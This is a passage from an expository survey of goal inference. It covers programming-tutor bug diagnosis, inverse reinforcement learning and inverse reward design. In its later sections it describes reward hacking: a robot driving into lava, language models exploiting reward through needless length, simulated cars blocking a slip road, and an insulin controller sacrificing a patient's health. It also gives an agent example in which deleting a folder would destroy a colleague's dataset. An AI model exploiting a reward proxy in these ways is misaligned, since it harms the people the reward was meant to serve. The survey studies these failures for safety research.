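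Those 137 programs contained 444 bugs, a little over three each. PROUST correctly identified 419 of them (94%) and raised 32 false alarms, so about 7% of the bugs it reported did not exist. This is impressive for programs with several interacting mistakes, but the 94% covers only the programs that PROUST classified as ones it could analyze. It excludes the bugs in the other 69 programs, which were presumably harder.

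Later secondary accounts of a test on the same number of programs give better figures, probably because PROUST had improved by then. They report that 89% of the programs had bugs, and that PROUST assigned full confidence to its interpretation in 81% of cases and could not interpret 4% at all. The 81% measures confidence rather than accuracy, so it isn't comparable with the 94%.

The number of bugs also depends on how one counts. PROUST's report on one 49-line program lists eleven problems. Four are variables the student forgot to give a starting value, and three are places where the program needs to check that Noah has entered any valid data. A tutor might treat these seven problems as two misunderstandings. So a high score for finding bugs doesn't necessarily mean an equally high score for finding the misunderstandings that caused them.

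PROUST did considerably better than MENO, an earlier system from the same research programme that looked for known bugs without considering the rest of the student's code. Johnson and Soloway say MENO "failed miserably". Its failure supports the view that a list of mistakes is not much use without some idea of what the student was trying to do.

### Unlisted plans and looser assignments

Somebody has to build the library of plans and errors by hand. Johnson and Soloway expected that PROUST would always have trouble with bugs too rare to be worth including and with plans that nobody had foreseen. In 1983 its knowledge covered only the rainfall problem, and four years later Wolz reported that it could still analyse programs for only a small set of assignments. The LISP tutor needed about 1,200 rules for an introductory course. In *Diagnosing Errors in Statistical Problem-Solving*, Sebrechts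 and Schooler found that the approach carries over to statistics. However, each new subject requires its own library.

PROUST also depends heavily on the assignment, which gives it the student's overall goal. It has to infer only how the student divided that goal into parts and tried to carry them out. If Noah had asked for a program that keeps useful weather records, each student would have had to decide what to record, and PROUST would have had to infer the student's goals from the code alone.

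Code can be ambiguous even when the assignment is precise. In *Classifying Bugs is a Tricky Business*, Johnson, Draper and Soloway (1983) consider two ways to handle a negative number in a simplified version of the rainfall problem. With the skip plan, the program prints a warning and leaves the number out of the calculation. With the filter plan, it keeps asking until it gets a number that isn't negative, then checks that the new number isn't 99999 before using it.

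They compare four faulty fragments with both plans. The fragments differ in whether the student used IF, which tests a condition once, or WHILE, which repeats as long as the condition holds. They also differ in whether the program immediately reads a replacement for the negative number. In all four, the step that adds to the total lacks the protection it needs.

| Code for a negative number | Bugs if the student meant to skip it | Bugs if the student meant to filter it |
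|---|---|---|
| WHILE, with a replacement | 3 | 1 |
| IF, without a replacement | 1 | 3 |
| IF, with a replacement | 2 | 2 |
| WHILE, without a replacement | 2 | 2 |

What a tutor should tell the student depends on which plan the student was following. In the table's first row, a student who meant to skip the number has confused IF with WHILE and needs help with conditional statements. A student who meant to filter it has written almost the whole plan correctly, and may just not have considered that someone could type 99999 straight after a negative number.

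The bug counts favour one plan in the first two rows and tie in the others. For IF with a replacement, the student's correct use of WHILE for the main loop suggests that they knew the difference and probably meant IF, although that leaves the extra reading step unexplained. For WHILE without a replacement, Johnson and colleagues found that the evidence outside the fragment didn't favour either plan. They warn that it can be exceedingly difficult to identify a plan from the code alone.

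Correcting the program doesn't reveal the student's plan either. One programmer might repair a fragment by completing the skip plan and another by completing the filter plan. Both repairs could work, but they would imply different bugs and misconceptions.

### Asking for the plan

Johnson and colleagues suggest interviewing the programmer, though they note that this is difficult with 200 students at different terminals. Bridge, a later programming tutor, asks students about their intentions as part of the exercise. Bonar and Cunningham (1988) argue in *BRIDGE* that this makes diagnosis far simpler than deriving intentions from a bug library, as PROUST does.

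One of Bridge's exercises is nearly identical to the averaging problem. The student first assembles instructions from menus of ordinary phrases, choosing "Read in", for example, and then specifying what to read. The student then turns the phrases into programming plans, which appear on the screen as pieces that fit together like a puzzle, and writes the Pascal code last. If the beginner who wrote "New := New + 1" had first assembled instructions that included a step for reading each integer, the tutor wouldn't have needed to guess what that line was for.

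Bridge still has to interpret what students tell it. Some describe the first round of a loop and add "and so on". Another person would understand this, but a computer needs the repetition spelled out. Bridge recognises four general ways of describing repetition, from naive to nearly expert, and bases its hints on the simplest one the student has partly completed. An instructor has to supply the requirements for a correct solution to each exercise, and students have to learn the idea of a plan from a workbook. Bridge reduces the guessing about intentions, but it still needs a library and can register only intentions that its menus can express.

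Language models could make the library less of an obstacle. Their training text includes many correct and incorrect ways of writing a program, so they can suggest plans and misconceptions that nobody has listed for a particular assignment. They could also suggest goals when an assignment is loosely specified. But these suggestions are only candidates, and having more of them doesn't settle a case in which two fit the code equally well. If a model confidently chooses the filter plan for the last fragment in the table, its confidence has to come from an expectation about what students usually mean, which may be wrong for this student even if it is right for most.

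We can therefore test a model's diagnosis by asking the student what they meant, or by checking whether it predicts the student's next wrong answer, the standard Brown and VanLehn applied to subtraction. It would be a mistake to rely instead on whether the model can repair the program.

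## How can a reward be inferred from demonstrations, including poor ones?

Plan recognisers and bug libraries require someone to list the possible goals, plans or mistakes in advance. Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from observed behaviour, needs a shorter list. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, someone only has to choose the features, and every set of weights is a candidate goal. The method still can't infer a goal that depends on anything other than those features.

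### Why not copy the behaviour?

An alternative to inferring a reward is behaviour cloning, which trains a policy to repeat the demonstrator's action in each recorded state. Its weakness is that small errors build up. A driving policy that drifts slightly off the road enters a state the demonstrator never visited, so it has no example to follow and drifts further.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) cites a 2011 result that quantifies the problem. If a clone errs at a rate ε on the demonstrator's own states, the bound on its mistakes over T steps grows with T² × ε. If the learner can act and an expert labels the right action in the states it reaches, the bound grows with only T × ε. With an error rate of one in a thousand and 100 steps, those terms are 10 mistakes and 0.1. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*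 says inverse reinforcement learning reduces this problem, but the 2011 result suggests that much of the benefit comes from letting the learner act during training, whether or not it infers a reward.

A better reason to infer a reward is that it can carry over to a new situation. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Failure* (Shiarlis, Messias and Whiteson, 2016) gives the example of a factory where the parts change shape or size. The old sequence of operations may no longer be best, but the purpose is the same, so a system that knows the reward can plan a new sequence. People can also edit a reward once it has been inferred. *rePIRL* (2026), a method that infers a reward for each word fragment in a language model's reasoning, suggests adding a penalty for length if the model that supplied the demonstrations was long-winded. And a system that knows what the demonstrator was trying to achieve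 may achieve it better than the demonstrator did.

### Three ways to choose a reward

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, assume that the demonstrator behaves optimally and ask which rewards would make that true. In every state s, the demonstrated action a* must lead to a future at least as good as any other action a would:

Σ P(s′ | s, a*) × V(s′) ≥ Σ P(s′ | s, a) × V(s′)

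Both sums run over the possible next states s′, and V(s′) is the discounted reward the demonstrator would collect from s′ onward. The reward for the current state doesn't appear, because it is the same whichever action the demonstrator takes.

A reward of zero everywhere passes this test, as do many other rewards. Ng and Russell therefore prefer rewards under which the demonstrated action beats the next best by a wide margin, and they penalize large rewards to keep the answer simple. A bigger practical problem is that the test assumes the demonstrator acts optimally, so one careless move makes the true reward fail.

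Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replace the test with a probability. They start with a prior over rewards and update it using noisy rationality at every step. For a reward R and a demonstration D:

P(R | D) ∝ P(R) × Π exp(β × Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β × Q(s, a′))

Here Q(s, a) is the total reward from taking action a in state s and then acting optimally under R. The product is over the recorded steps, and the sum is over every action a′ available at each step. A careless move now lowers the probability of the true reward without reducing it to zero. The drawback is the computation required, because the system must recompute Q for every reward it considers.

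Modelling a person as choosing one action at a time can give equally good routes different probabilities, depending on where the roads fork. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) illustrates this with three equally good routes from A to B, two of which share a first road and then split. A person who picks at random between equally good actions takes the separate route half the time and each of the others a quarter of the time. On the way back, the probabilities can be different even though the person's preferences are the same.

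Ziebart and colleagues therefore give probabilities to whole routes. They require the average features of the predicted routes to match those of the demonstrations. Many sets of probabilities can do that, so they choose the most even one, the one with the maximum entropy, because any other would add a preference that the averages don't support. The solution always has this form, where f(route) lists a route's features and w their weights:

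P(route) = exp(w · f(route)) / Σ exp(w · f(route′))

Routes with equal rewards now have equal probabilities. There is no separate β, because the size of the weights plays the same role.

### Three routes to work

Suppose a commuter has three routes to work, and a system records 14 trips. The features are minutes and turns.

| Route | Minutes | Turns | Trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring road | 12 | 2 | 8 |
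| High street | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| River road | 16 | 2 | 2 |

The demonstrated trips average 12 minutes and 3.14 turns. The system starts with both weights at zero, which makes each route equally likely and gives predicted averages of 12.67 minutes and 3.33 turns. Both are too high, so it lowers both weights, recalculates the averages and repeats until they match the demonstrated ones.

It ends with a weight of −0.35 for each minute and −0.35 for each turn, so the commuter will apparently accept one extra minute to avoid one turn. Adding each route's minutes and turns gives totals of 14, 16 and 18, and every two extra points halve a route's probability. The probabilities are therefore 0.57, 0.29 and 0.14, the same as the recorded shares. They match exactly because the example has only three routes, which leaves just one set of probabilities that fits both averages. A real city has far more routes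 than features, so many sets of probabilities can fit the averages, and the preference for evenness largely determines which one is chosen.

Now a new road opens, and the journey on it takes 9 minutes and 3 turns. A cloned policy has no examples of this road, but the inferred weights give it a cost of 12, so the system predicts that the commuter will use it for 53% of trips.

The weights can also improve on the commuter's own choices. On the original three routes, the commuter's trips have an average cost of 15.14, while always taking the ring road has a cost of 14. This is a real improvement only if the other trips were lapses. If the commuter took the high street to drop off a child, the system has treated a deliberate choice as an error because its features don't include the drop-off.

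Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, who covered more than 100,000 miles. The road network had over 300,000 segments, and 22 features described each route's roads and turns. After training on a fifth of the usable trips, the system predicted the routes of 7,403 others from their start and destination. In 53.0% of those trips, the prediction matched at least 90% of the distance driven. The figure was 50.8% for the best version of the action-by-action model and 43.1% for a model that predicted the fastest route. Most of the gain over the fastest-route model therefore came from inferring a reward, and less came from the choice between the two human models.

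If the true reward is a weighted sum of the chosen features, a learner that matches the demonstrator's average features earns the same reward as the demonstrator, whatever the weights are. Ziebart and colleagues take this guarantee from an earlier paper by Abbeel and Ng, *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. It also means that a learner that matches a bad driver will drive just as badly.

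### Learning from ranked attempts

One way to overcome this limit is to have someone rank the demonstrations. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (2019) introduced T-REX, which trains a neural network to predict a reward for each state so that higher-ranked demonstrations have higher total rewards. The training treats each pair of ranked demonstrations as a comparison under noisy rationality. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm then searches for behaviour with a high predicted reward.

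If three recordings show a robot walking one, two and three metres before falling, a learner that matches their average will walk two metres. Suppose the recordings are also ranked, with longer walks higher. A reward that increases with distance explains this ranking and is higher still for a ten-metre walk, which nobody has demonstrated. However, other rewards may fit the ranking too. If the robot leaned further forward in each better attempt, a reward for leaning would explain the ranking just as well, and maximising it would probably make the robot fall over.

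The 2019 tests used three simulated robots and sets of mediocre demonstrations of varying quality. For two of the robots, a running figure called HalfCheetah and a one-legged Hopper, T-REX did significantly better than its demonstrations at every level of quality. The tests compared T-REX with a form of behaviour cloning that used only the best demonstration and with GAIL, which trains a learner until a classifier can't distinguish its behaviour from the demonstrations. GAIL had access to the demonstrator's actions, which T-REX didn't need. But T-REX had the rankings, so the tests are stronger evidence that rankings are useful than that T-REX makes better use of the same information.

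### Learning from failures

Good demonstrations leave another gap, because an expert who always avoids an obstacle never shows what is wrong with hitting it. When Shiarlis and colleagues applied ordinary inverse reinforcement learning to a small grid with an obstacle, the inferred reward was flat around the obstacle. That reward would not discourage a robot that started somewhere new from driving through it.

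Their method adds demonstrations labelled as failures. Each feature has two weights, which the system adds together. The first moves the learner's average towards that of the successful demonstrations, as in the commuting example. The second pushes it away from the failures:

failure weight = (learner's average − failures' average) / λ

If the failed runs average one collision each, the learner's current policy averages 0.2, and λ is 2, collisions get a failure weight of −0.4. If the learner and the failed runs reach the target equally often, reaching the target gets a failure weight of zero. The learner therefore doesn't learn to avoid what a failed run did right. The system starts with a large λ, so the failures have almost no effect at first, and reduces λ each round.

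In the main simulation, a robot had to reach a target without hitting a moving obstacle. The method did better on this task than ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, including when the failed demonstrations also reached the target. It still did better as the number of starting positions with successful demonstrations rose from 5 to 2,000, while the failed ones came from only 5. When the successful demonstrations showed only how to reach the target and the failed ones showed only collisions, the method learned both to reach the target and to avoid the obstacle.

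Shiarlis and colleagues also collected 47 expert runs with a telepresence robot, which had to approach one person politely while avoiding another. For safety, they produced 59 failures in a simulator by deliberately running into people, following them or standing beside them. Adding the failures helped here as well, but the evaluation was indirect because nobody knows the true reward for politeness. They inferred one reward from the good runs and another from the bad ones, treated both as the truth and generated new data from them. They left testing on a real robot to future work.

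Xie, Li and Zhang combine the same idea with a distribution over rewards in *Learning Virtual Grasp with Failed Demonstrations via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, using failed grasps to rule out some of the possible rewards. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) doesn't need a good demonstrator and instead combines demonstrations from several imperfect ones. One of its experiments, with a language model that uses arithmetic tools, checks whether the learned reward is higher for a fully correct sequence of tools than for one with a single wrong tool.

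### Rewards for language models

Sun and van der Schaar describe text generation as a decision process with the reward missing. The state is the text so far, the action is the next word or word fragment, and the next state is the longer text. In this description, fine-tuning a model on example answers is behaviour cloning. A reward inferred from people's choices can be used to guide further training or to pick the best of several drafts. People usually find it easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one.

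They therefore count training on human feedback as inverse reinforcement learning, including direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts a model to fit people's choices without building a separate reward model. By that definition the field's ideas are in everyday use, although mostly with comparisons as the evidence. Inferring a reward from demonstrations alone is less established, and recent work has focused on whether it adds anything to fine-tuning.

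Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, test this with a reward that people can inspect. The reward uses eight features of an answer, including its length, its topics, and scores for helpfulness and harmlessness. A simple classifier learns to separate demonstrations from the model's own answers, and an answer earns more reward the more it resembles a demonstration. The system retrains the classifier as the model changes. Despite the title, the demonstrations came from another language model, GPT-5.1, which wrote separate answers for adults and children.

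On new prompts, the classifier scored a random demonstration above a random model answer 83% of the time for adults and 91% for children. It was much less useful for choosing among 16 answers from the same model, where its choice beat a random alternative in 58.2% of the comparisons that didn't end in a tie. This may be because the 16 answers were so similar.

Training produced larger gains. The table gives win rates after training with 4,000 demonstrations, measured against the original 3-billion-parameter model.

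| Training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning alone | 79.0% |
| Inferred reward alone | 72.1% |
| Fine-tuning, then maximising helpfulness and harmlessness scores | 73.8% |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO | 82.0% |
| Fine-tuning, then the inferred reward | 85.8% |

Maximising the two scores directly made the fine-tuned model worse, while a reward that included the same scores among its features made it better. The demonstrations apparently contained information about how to combine the features, which fine-tuning had not fully used. With only 500 demonstrations, the inferred reward alone reached 64.6%, compared with 57.9% for fine-tuning. But the margins of error for the table's last two rows overlap, and the judge was another language model, so the experiment doesn't show that people would prefer the results.

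*Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (October 2026) extends the approach to reasoning. Its method learns a reward from reference answers, without examples of the reasoning behind them or a program to check whether an answer is right.

### Reconstructing a model's training reward

Inverse reinforcement learning can also treat a trained language model as the demonstrator and infer the reward it was trained on. An auditor may want to know what a developer's reward model encouraged, but that model is often private or hard to interpret. Researchers can test the method by training a language model on a known reward, hiding that reward and trying to recover it.

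Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, trained two small Pythia models (70 million and 410 million parameters) to produce less toxic text. They then looked for a reward that scored the trained models' non-toxic outputs above toxic outputs from the original models. The recovered rewards separated toxic from non-toxic sentences with 84.15% and 88.52% accuracy, although the abstract has "up to 85%".

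Those figures are weaker evidence of reconstruction than they seem. The recovered rewards were slightly more accurate than the original reward, whereas a perfect copy would have repeated the original's mistakes. The method also received text already sorted into toxic and non-toxic, which was a strong hint about what the reward was for. Retraining is a more direct test. In one set of prompts, the smaller model's probability of producing toxic text was 12.4% before training, 6.7% after training on the original reward and 6.2% after training on the recovered one. For the larger model, both rewards reduced it only from about 24% to 22%. The method also depended on the original training having worked. When that training had gone badly, the smaller model's recovered reward was no more accurate than chance, and retraining on it made the model more toxic.

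Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, compare a model's answers before and after training on human feedback. They adapt the maximum-entropy formula, with the untrained model's probabilities in place of an even starting point. Apart from a scale factor and a constant for each prompt, the reward for an answer is then

R(answer) = log(P(answer | trained model) / P(answer | original model))

An answer that training made twice as likely scores 0.69 more than one whose probability stayed the same. The system can learn these scores without access to the probabilities, by training a reward model to pick out one answer from the trained model among several from the original.

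The reconstructed rewards correlated with the true ones at 0.89 or higher in every configuration. Models retrained on them won between about 48% and 52% of comparisons with the models they were meant to reproduce. This is stronger evidence than classification accuracy. However, Beigi and colleagues accept that different rewards can produce the same behaviour, and they claim only to explain how training changed the model.

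They also break the reconstructed reward into features and look for those that are unusually active in answers known to exploit the reward, for example by being needlessly long. These features identify such answers with more than 90% precision. An auditor needs some examples of the exploit first, so the method is better at explaining a known problem than at discovering a new one. It also recovers the proxy reward used in training, including its mistakes, so if the developer accidentally rewarded length, an accurate reconstruction will reward length too.

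## What can be learned from a reward function that was written wrongly?

Inverse reward design takes a reward function that somebody wrote, which may be wrong, and infers which true rewards could have led them to write it.

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli et al., 2017) illustrates the problem with an engineer, Alice, whose robot has to drive to a target. She expects it to meet only dirt and grass, so she writes a reward for arriving quickly and staying off the grass. The robot behaves well on those maps, but then it meets lava. If it treats her reward as the definition of its task, it has no reason to avoid the lava and may drive straight in. If it treats the reward as evidence of what she wants, it can conclude that she chose well for maps of dirt and grass, but that it can't infer from her choice what she wants it to do about lava.

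### The designer's choice

The human model is noisy rationality again, but the options are now reward functions. Alice chooses from the proxies she could have written, and she tends to choose one that makes the robot behave well in training, as judged by the true reward. For a proxy q and a true reward r:

P(q | r) = exp(β × V(q, r)) / Z(r)

V(q, r) is the true value of the behaviour that q produces in training. Z(r) is the normalising term, the sum of exp(β × V(q′, r)) over every proxy q′ that Alice could have written. Only the resulting behaviour matters, so two proxies that make the robot behave identically in training are equally likely. Bayes' rule then inverts the model:

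P(r | q) ∝ P(r) × exp(β × V(q, r)) / Z(r)

Suppose a training map has a six-step route over dirt and a four-step route that crosses two cells of grass. Alice's proxy subtracts 1 point per step and 2 more per cell of grass, so the robot takes the dirt route, which loses 6 points rather than 8. The true penalty per cell of grass is either 2 or 0, with equal probability. For simplicity, suppose also that she could have written only this proxy or one that sends the robot over the grass.

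The dirt route is worth −6 whether or not grass carries a penalty, so V alone can't distinguish the two cases. The difference comes from Z. If the true penalty for grass is 2, the other proxy would have produced a route worth −8, and at β = 1 Alice writes the proxy she did with probability 0.88. If there is no penalty, the other route is worth −4, and the probability is 0.12. The posterior probability of a penalty of 2 is therefore 0.88.

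Z is also the hard part to compute. It differs between candidate rewards, so it doesn't cancel, and it depends on every proxy the designer might have written. The system has to solve a planning problem for each proxy to find out how the robot would behave, and there are infinitely many proxies if the weights can be any number.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use two approximations. One draws a limited sample of proxies, plans for each and adds up the results. They found that including the candidate true reward in the sample helped. The other replaces the sum over proxies with a sum over all the trajectories the robot could follow in training, and raises that sum to the power β. This gives the maximum-entropy method that Ziebart and colleagues used on taxi routes. The robot works out what it would do in training under the proxy, then treats that behaviour as β demonstrations by Alice, where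 β rises with confidence in her skill as a designer.

### The weight on lava

No training route crosses lava, so changing lava's weight changes neither V nor Z, and the posterior for that weight equals the prior. Suppose the weight is −10, 0 or +10 with equal probability, and that crossing one cell of lava on a new map saves 3 points compared with driving round it.

| True weight on lava | Value of crossing, if going round counts as zero | Value of going round, if crossing counts as zero |
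|---|---|---|
| −10 | −7 | +7 |
| 0 | +3 | −3 |
| +10 | +13 | −13 |
| Average | +3 | −3 |
| Worst case | −7 | −13 |

The average weight is 0, so crossing gains 3 points on average, and a planner that maximises expected value crosses. It does so even though the robot's inference correctly left the weight of lava undetermined. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues explain that maximising expected reward over many candidate reward functions is the same as maximising their average, which discards the uncertainty. A planner that guards against the worst case goes round, because crossing could score −7 and going round scores 0.

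A more pessimistic prior would also keep the robot out. With probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 for the three weights, the average weight is −4, so crossing loses a point on average and even the ordinary planner goes round. In the 2017 reviews of *Inverse Reward Design*, one referee asked what to do about the prior but accepted that there is no universal answer.

The table's last column shows how worst-case planning can fail. If crossing the lava counts as zero, it carries no risk, while going round could lose 13 points, so the cautious robot now drives into the lava even though the map is the same. A worst-case planner therefore needs a sensible reference point to count as zero. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared three: the robot's initial state, its average behaviour in training, and the full range of trajectories open to it. Average training behaviour worked best, probably because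 the test maps looked much like the training maps. An advantage of using the initial state is that a very uncertain robot tends to stay where it is.

They also let the worst case change at every step, so one candidate reward could supply the penalty for lava and another the penalty for grass. This is more pessimistic than any single candidate, but it worked much better. The robot has only a limited sample of candidates, and the sample may not include one that is pessimistic about every kind of terrain at once.

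### The Lavaland experiments

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in a grid world called Lavaland. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, while the test maps were 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass. The researchers compared a robot that took the proxy literally with robots that used inverse reward design and worst-case planning, and measured the share of runs in which each robot entered lava.

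In the side-effect condition, the robot could recognise lava, but Alice's training maps contained none. In the reward-hacking condition, the robot had two sensors that always agreed in training. On the test maps, lava looked like grass to the first sensor and like the target to the second. A robot that took its proxy reward literally might head for the lava if that reward relied on the second sensor. Inverse reward design treats rewards based on either sensor as equally likely, so the cautious robot went to a target that both sensors recognised.

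The hidden-terrain condition removed the lava detector. Each cell produced 50 sensor readings that varied with the terrain, and the designer forgot that lava might exist. The proxy reward was meant to score 1 for the target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. One version fitted the proxy directly to the raw readings from 1,000 examples. Another first classified each cell as dirt, grass or target and then scored the label, so it always mislabelled lava.

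Hadfield-Menell and colleagues report the shares only in a bar chart, with an axis marked up to 40% for the first two conditions and up to 80% for hidden terrain. Inverse reward design reliably avoided lava in the first two, and its results with raw readings followed much the same pattern. Many sets of weights on the 50 readings can fit dirt, grass and target equally well but give lava different values, so the robot avoids it. Every method did worse with the classifier. A robot that took the reward literally was fairly likely to find at least one lava cell labelled as a target, and the inference relied on labels that had lost much of the information in the readings.

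This is good evidence that the method can identify what a designer didn't consider, but the test was easy to pass. It measured only whether the robot avoided lava, so a robot that never moved would have had a perfect score. The human model assumes that the designer chose a proxy because it worked well in training, but in the first two conditions the proxies were random. Another referee asked for a test on a real problem with a reward written by a human.

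### What the designer didn't say

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare the inference to pragmatics, the study of how people interpret language in context. "Some of the apples are red" is literally true if all of them are, but listeners usually take it to mean that some aren't, because a speaker who meant all would have said so. Models of this reasoning include a literal listener, who knows only what the words mean, and a speaker, who chooses words to convey a meaning to that listener. The real listener works backwards from the words to the meaning. In inverse reward design, Alice is the speaker, and the literal listener is a robot that maximises her proxy in training.

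Alice's failure to penalise lava is evidence about her preferences only if a penalty could have changed the robot's route in training. The training map had no lava, so the missing penalty isn't evidence either way. Suppose instead that the map had contained the same lava shortcut, that Alice's proxy had still sent the robot across it, and that she could also have written a proxy that sent it round. With β = 1, the chance of her writing the proxy she did would be about 0.0009 if lava's true weight were −10, 0.95 if it were 0, and almost 1 if it were +10. The posterior for −10 would fall from one third to about 1 in 2,000, so the missing penalty would be strong evidence that she didn't mind lava.

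The robot therefore has to know which settings Alice had in mind. If it wrongly believes that she tested on lava, it will interpret the missing lava penalty as permission to cross lava. It also needs to know what she could have written. If her software offered weights only for dirt, grass and the target, the robot could learn nothing from the missing penalty, even if there was lava on the map. A post on the forum LessWrong, *introduction to choice set misspecification in reward*, describes experiments in which the robot assumes the wrong set of options.

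The same reasoning applies to a request in ordinary language. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) treats a user's prompt as the proxy and their unstated intent as the true reward. The gap between the two includes requirements the user never stated, constraints they took for granted, and alternatives they rejected without recording why. Suppose a user tells an agent to empty a temporary folder that had always held only disposable files, but a colleague has since put the only copy of a dataset there. By the reasoning of inverse reward design, the instruction is evidence of what the user wants done with disposable files, but not with the dataset. However, a prompt doesn't come with a training map, so the agent has to guess what the user thought was in the folder.

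### Where the method stops working

Worst-case planning makes the robot avoid unfamiliar good things as well as bad ones, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge. If lava's true weight is +10, the cautious robot gives up 13 points by going round it. They expected follow-up questions to the designer to be the main remedy, and *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) builds on that idea.

They also assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of features. If the robot described terrain by its red, green and blue values, probably no weighted sum of those values would express what Alice wants, so every reward function in the posterior would be wrong. Their version works only in small worlds because inference involves solving planning problems.

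The most serious limitation may be the model of the designer's errors. It treats mistakes as independent and random, but people often repeat the same mistakes. For example, a designer might forget about noise in every reward she writes.

This matters for the most natural extension of the method. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), the designer writes a separate proxy for each environment instead of a single one that has to work in all of them. The system multiplies the evidence together:

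P(r | all proxies) ∝ P(r) × Π P(proxy i | r, environment i)

If one map has grass and another has lava, the proxy written for the first is informative about grass and the proxy written for the second is informative about lava. The formula assumes that, given the true reward, the designer writes each proxy independently. If the maps contained noise, ten proxies that all ignore it would therefore count as ten separate pieces of evidence that noise doesn't matter.

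Hadfield-Menell (2021) argues in *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* that, under fairly broad conditions, optimising any fixed but incomplete version of a person's preferences eventually causes arbitrarily large losses, partly because the things it leaves out compete for the same resources as the things it includes. His proposed solutions are to keep updating the incentives and to limit the system's impact.

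Some recent work keeps the caution but puts less emphasis on inferring what the designer meant. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains a policy against a set of plausible proxies, those that correlate well enough with the true reward. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) weakens the effect of training wherever the written reward is likely to be far from the true one. These methods don't need to know which maps Alice had in mind, but they also can't use that knowledge to infer that her reward is sound on grass and worthless on lava.

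### Rewriting a reward by trial and error

Engineers usually fix a bad reward by training a system on it, watching what goes wrong and editing the reward. Language models can now do much of this. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), Claude Opus 5 writes eight candidate rewards in each of a search's five rounds, and a policy is trained on every candidate, for a total of 40. Before training, automatic checks confirm that the code runs and returns finite numbers, but they don't test whether the reward matches what the designer intended, so a reward that ignored a hazard such as lava would pass.

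The real test of a reward function is how the policy trained on it behaves. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) briefly trains a policy on each candidate reward and measures how often it succeeds at the task. *ROOT* (2026) searches for rewards that produce a behaviour the user specified. It films the trained robot from several angles, records whether the last change had the expected effect, and plans what to keep and what to change next.

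Like inverse reward design, these systems treat a written reward as a draft, but they judge the draft by its results, so they need some other statement of the goal, such as a success measure or a description of the behaviour. If that statement has a gap, each of the 40 attempts is another chance for the search to find it. These systems can also correct only mistakes that show up in the simulator, and Alice's simulator would not include lava.

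### Repairing a reward with comparisons

A repair can keep most of a reward and change only the faulty part. Beigi and colleagues reconstruct a reward from a language model, divide it into a clean part and a part that encourages exploits, and propose four ways to retrain the model. The first maximises the clean part alone, and the second subtracts reward for exploits. The third applies a penalty that rises when exploits exceed a set limit and relaxes when they fall below it. The fourth reinforces the model's own answers that score well without exploits. All four depend on identifying the exploits correctly. If the exploit is needless length, for example, a crude penalty will also discourage long answers to questions that need them.

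*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) uses people's comparisons of behaviour to find faults in a written reward. Its method, Preference-Based Reward Repair, adds a learned correction to that reward. The system trains a policy on the current reward, then collects trajectories from it and from a reference policy, such as one that copies a few human demonstrations. People say which trajectory in each pair is better, and the system updates the correction and repeats the process.

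A single comparison doesn't determine how to correct the reward. Suppose the written reward gives 10 points to automated cars that block a slip road and 8 to ordinary driving, but a person prefers the ordinary driving. Lowering the first score to 6 or raising the second to 12 would explain the choice equally well, since either gives it a probability of 0.88 at β = 1. The method favours lowering the first, because most known cases of reward hacking come from rewards that score bad behaviour too highly. It also discourages changes where the written reward already ranks a pair correctly. Both preferences weaken over successive rounds, in case the reward is wrong in some other way. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues removed both preferences, the repaired reward began to favour the reference policy's mistakes.

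They tested the method on four simulated tasks with known faults:

| Task | Fault in the written reward | What maximising it leads to |
|---|---|---|
| Setting pandemic rules | It leaves out the political cost of lockdowns | Strict lockdowns continue when infection rates are low |
| Giving insulin to a diabetic patient | It puts the cost of treatment first | The patient's health suffers to save money |
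| Controlling automated cars on a motorway | It measures average speed | The cars block a slip road so that others can't join |
| Watering tomatoes | Tomatoes look watered from the sprinkler's square | Some tomatoes never get water |

In every task except traffic, the repair method significantly outperformed each alternative in at least one round. After the first round of comparisons, no alternative significantly outperformed it in any task. The alternatives included learning a reward from scratch and learning a correction without the special preferences or the reference policy. The method still performed well with a random reference policy, although each result averages only three runs. On the insulin task, training for longer on the repaired reward eventually made performance worse, so the repair was probably incomplete.

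Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out that inverse reward design assumes that the written reward leads to nearly optimal behaviour, at least where the designer tested it. Their method doesn't assume this and can start from a reward that fails badly. But it needs new judgements from people, and it bases its correction only on what the compared trajectories contain. A simulator without lava would give it no comparisons involving lava, so Alice's original problem would remain.

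In these tests, a program that knew the true reward made the judgements. It chose by noisy rationality, the same human model that the method assumes. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that collecting enough comparisons from experts would have been too expensive. A real expert would have to compare whole trajectories, which run to 192 steps for the pandemic task and 5,760 for the insulin task. Probably no one could judge records that long as consistently as the program did, and an expert who looked mainly at the last few hours of each would make errors that the method's human model doesn't account for.

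## What if the person is biased or misinformed, or the system's model of the person is wrong?

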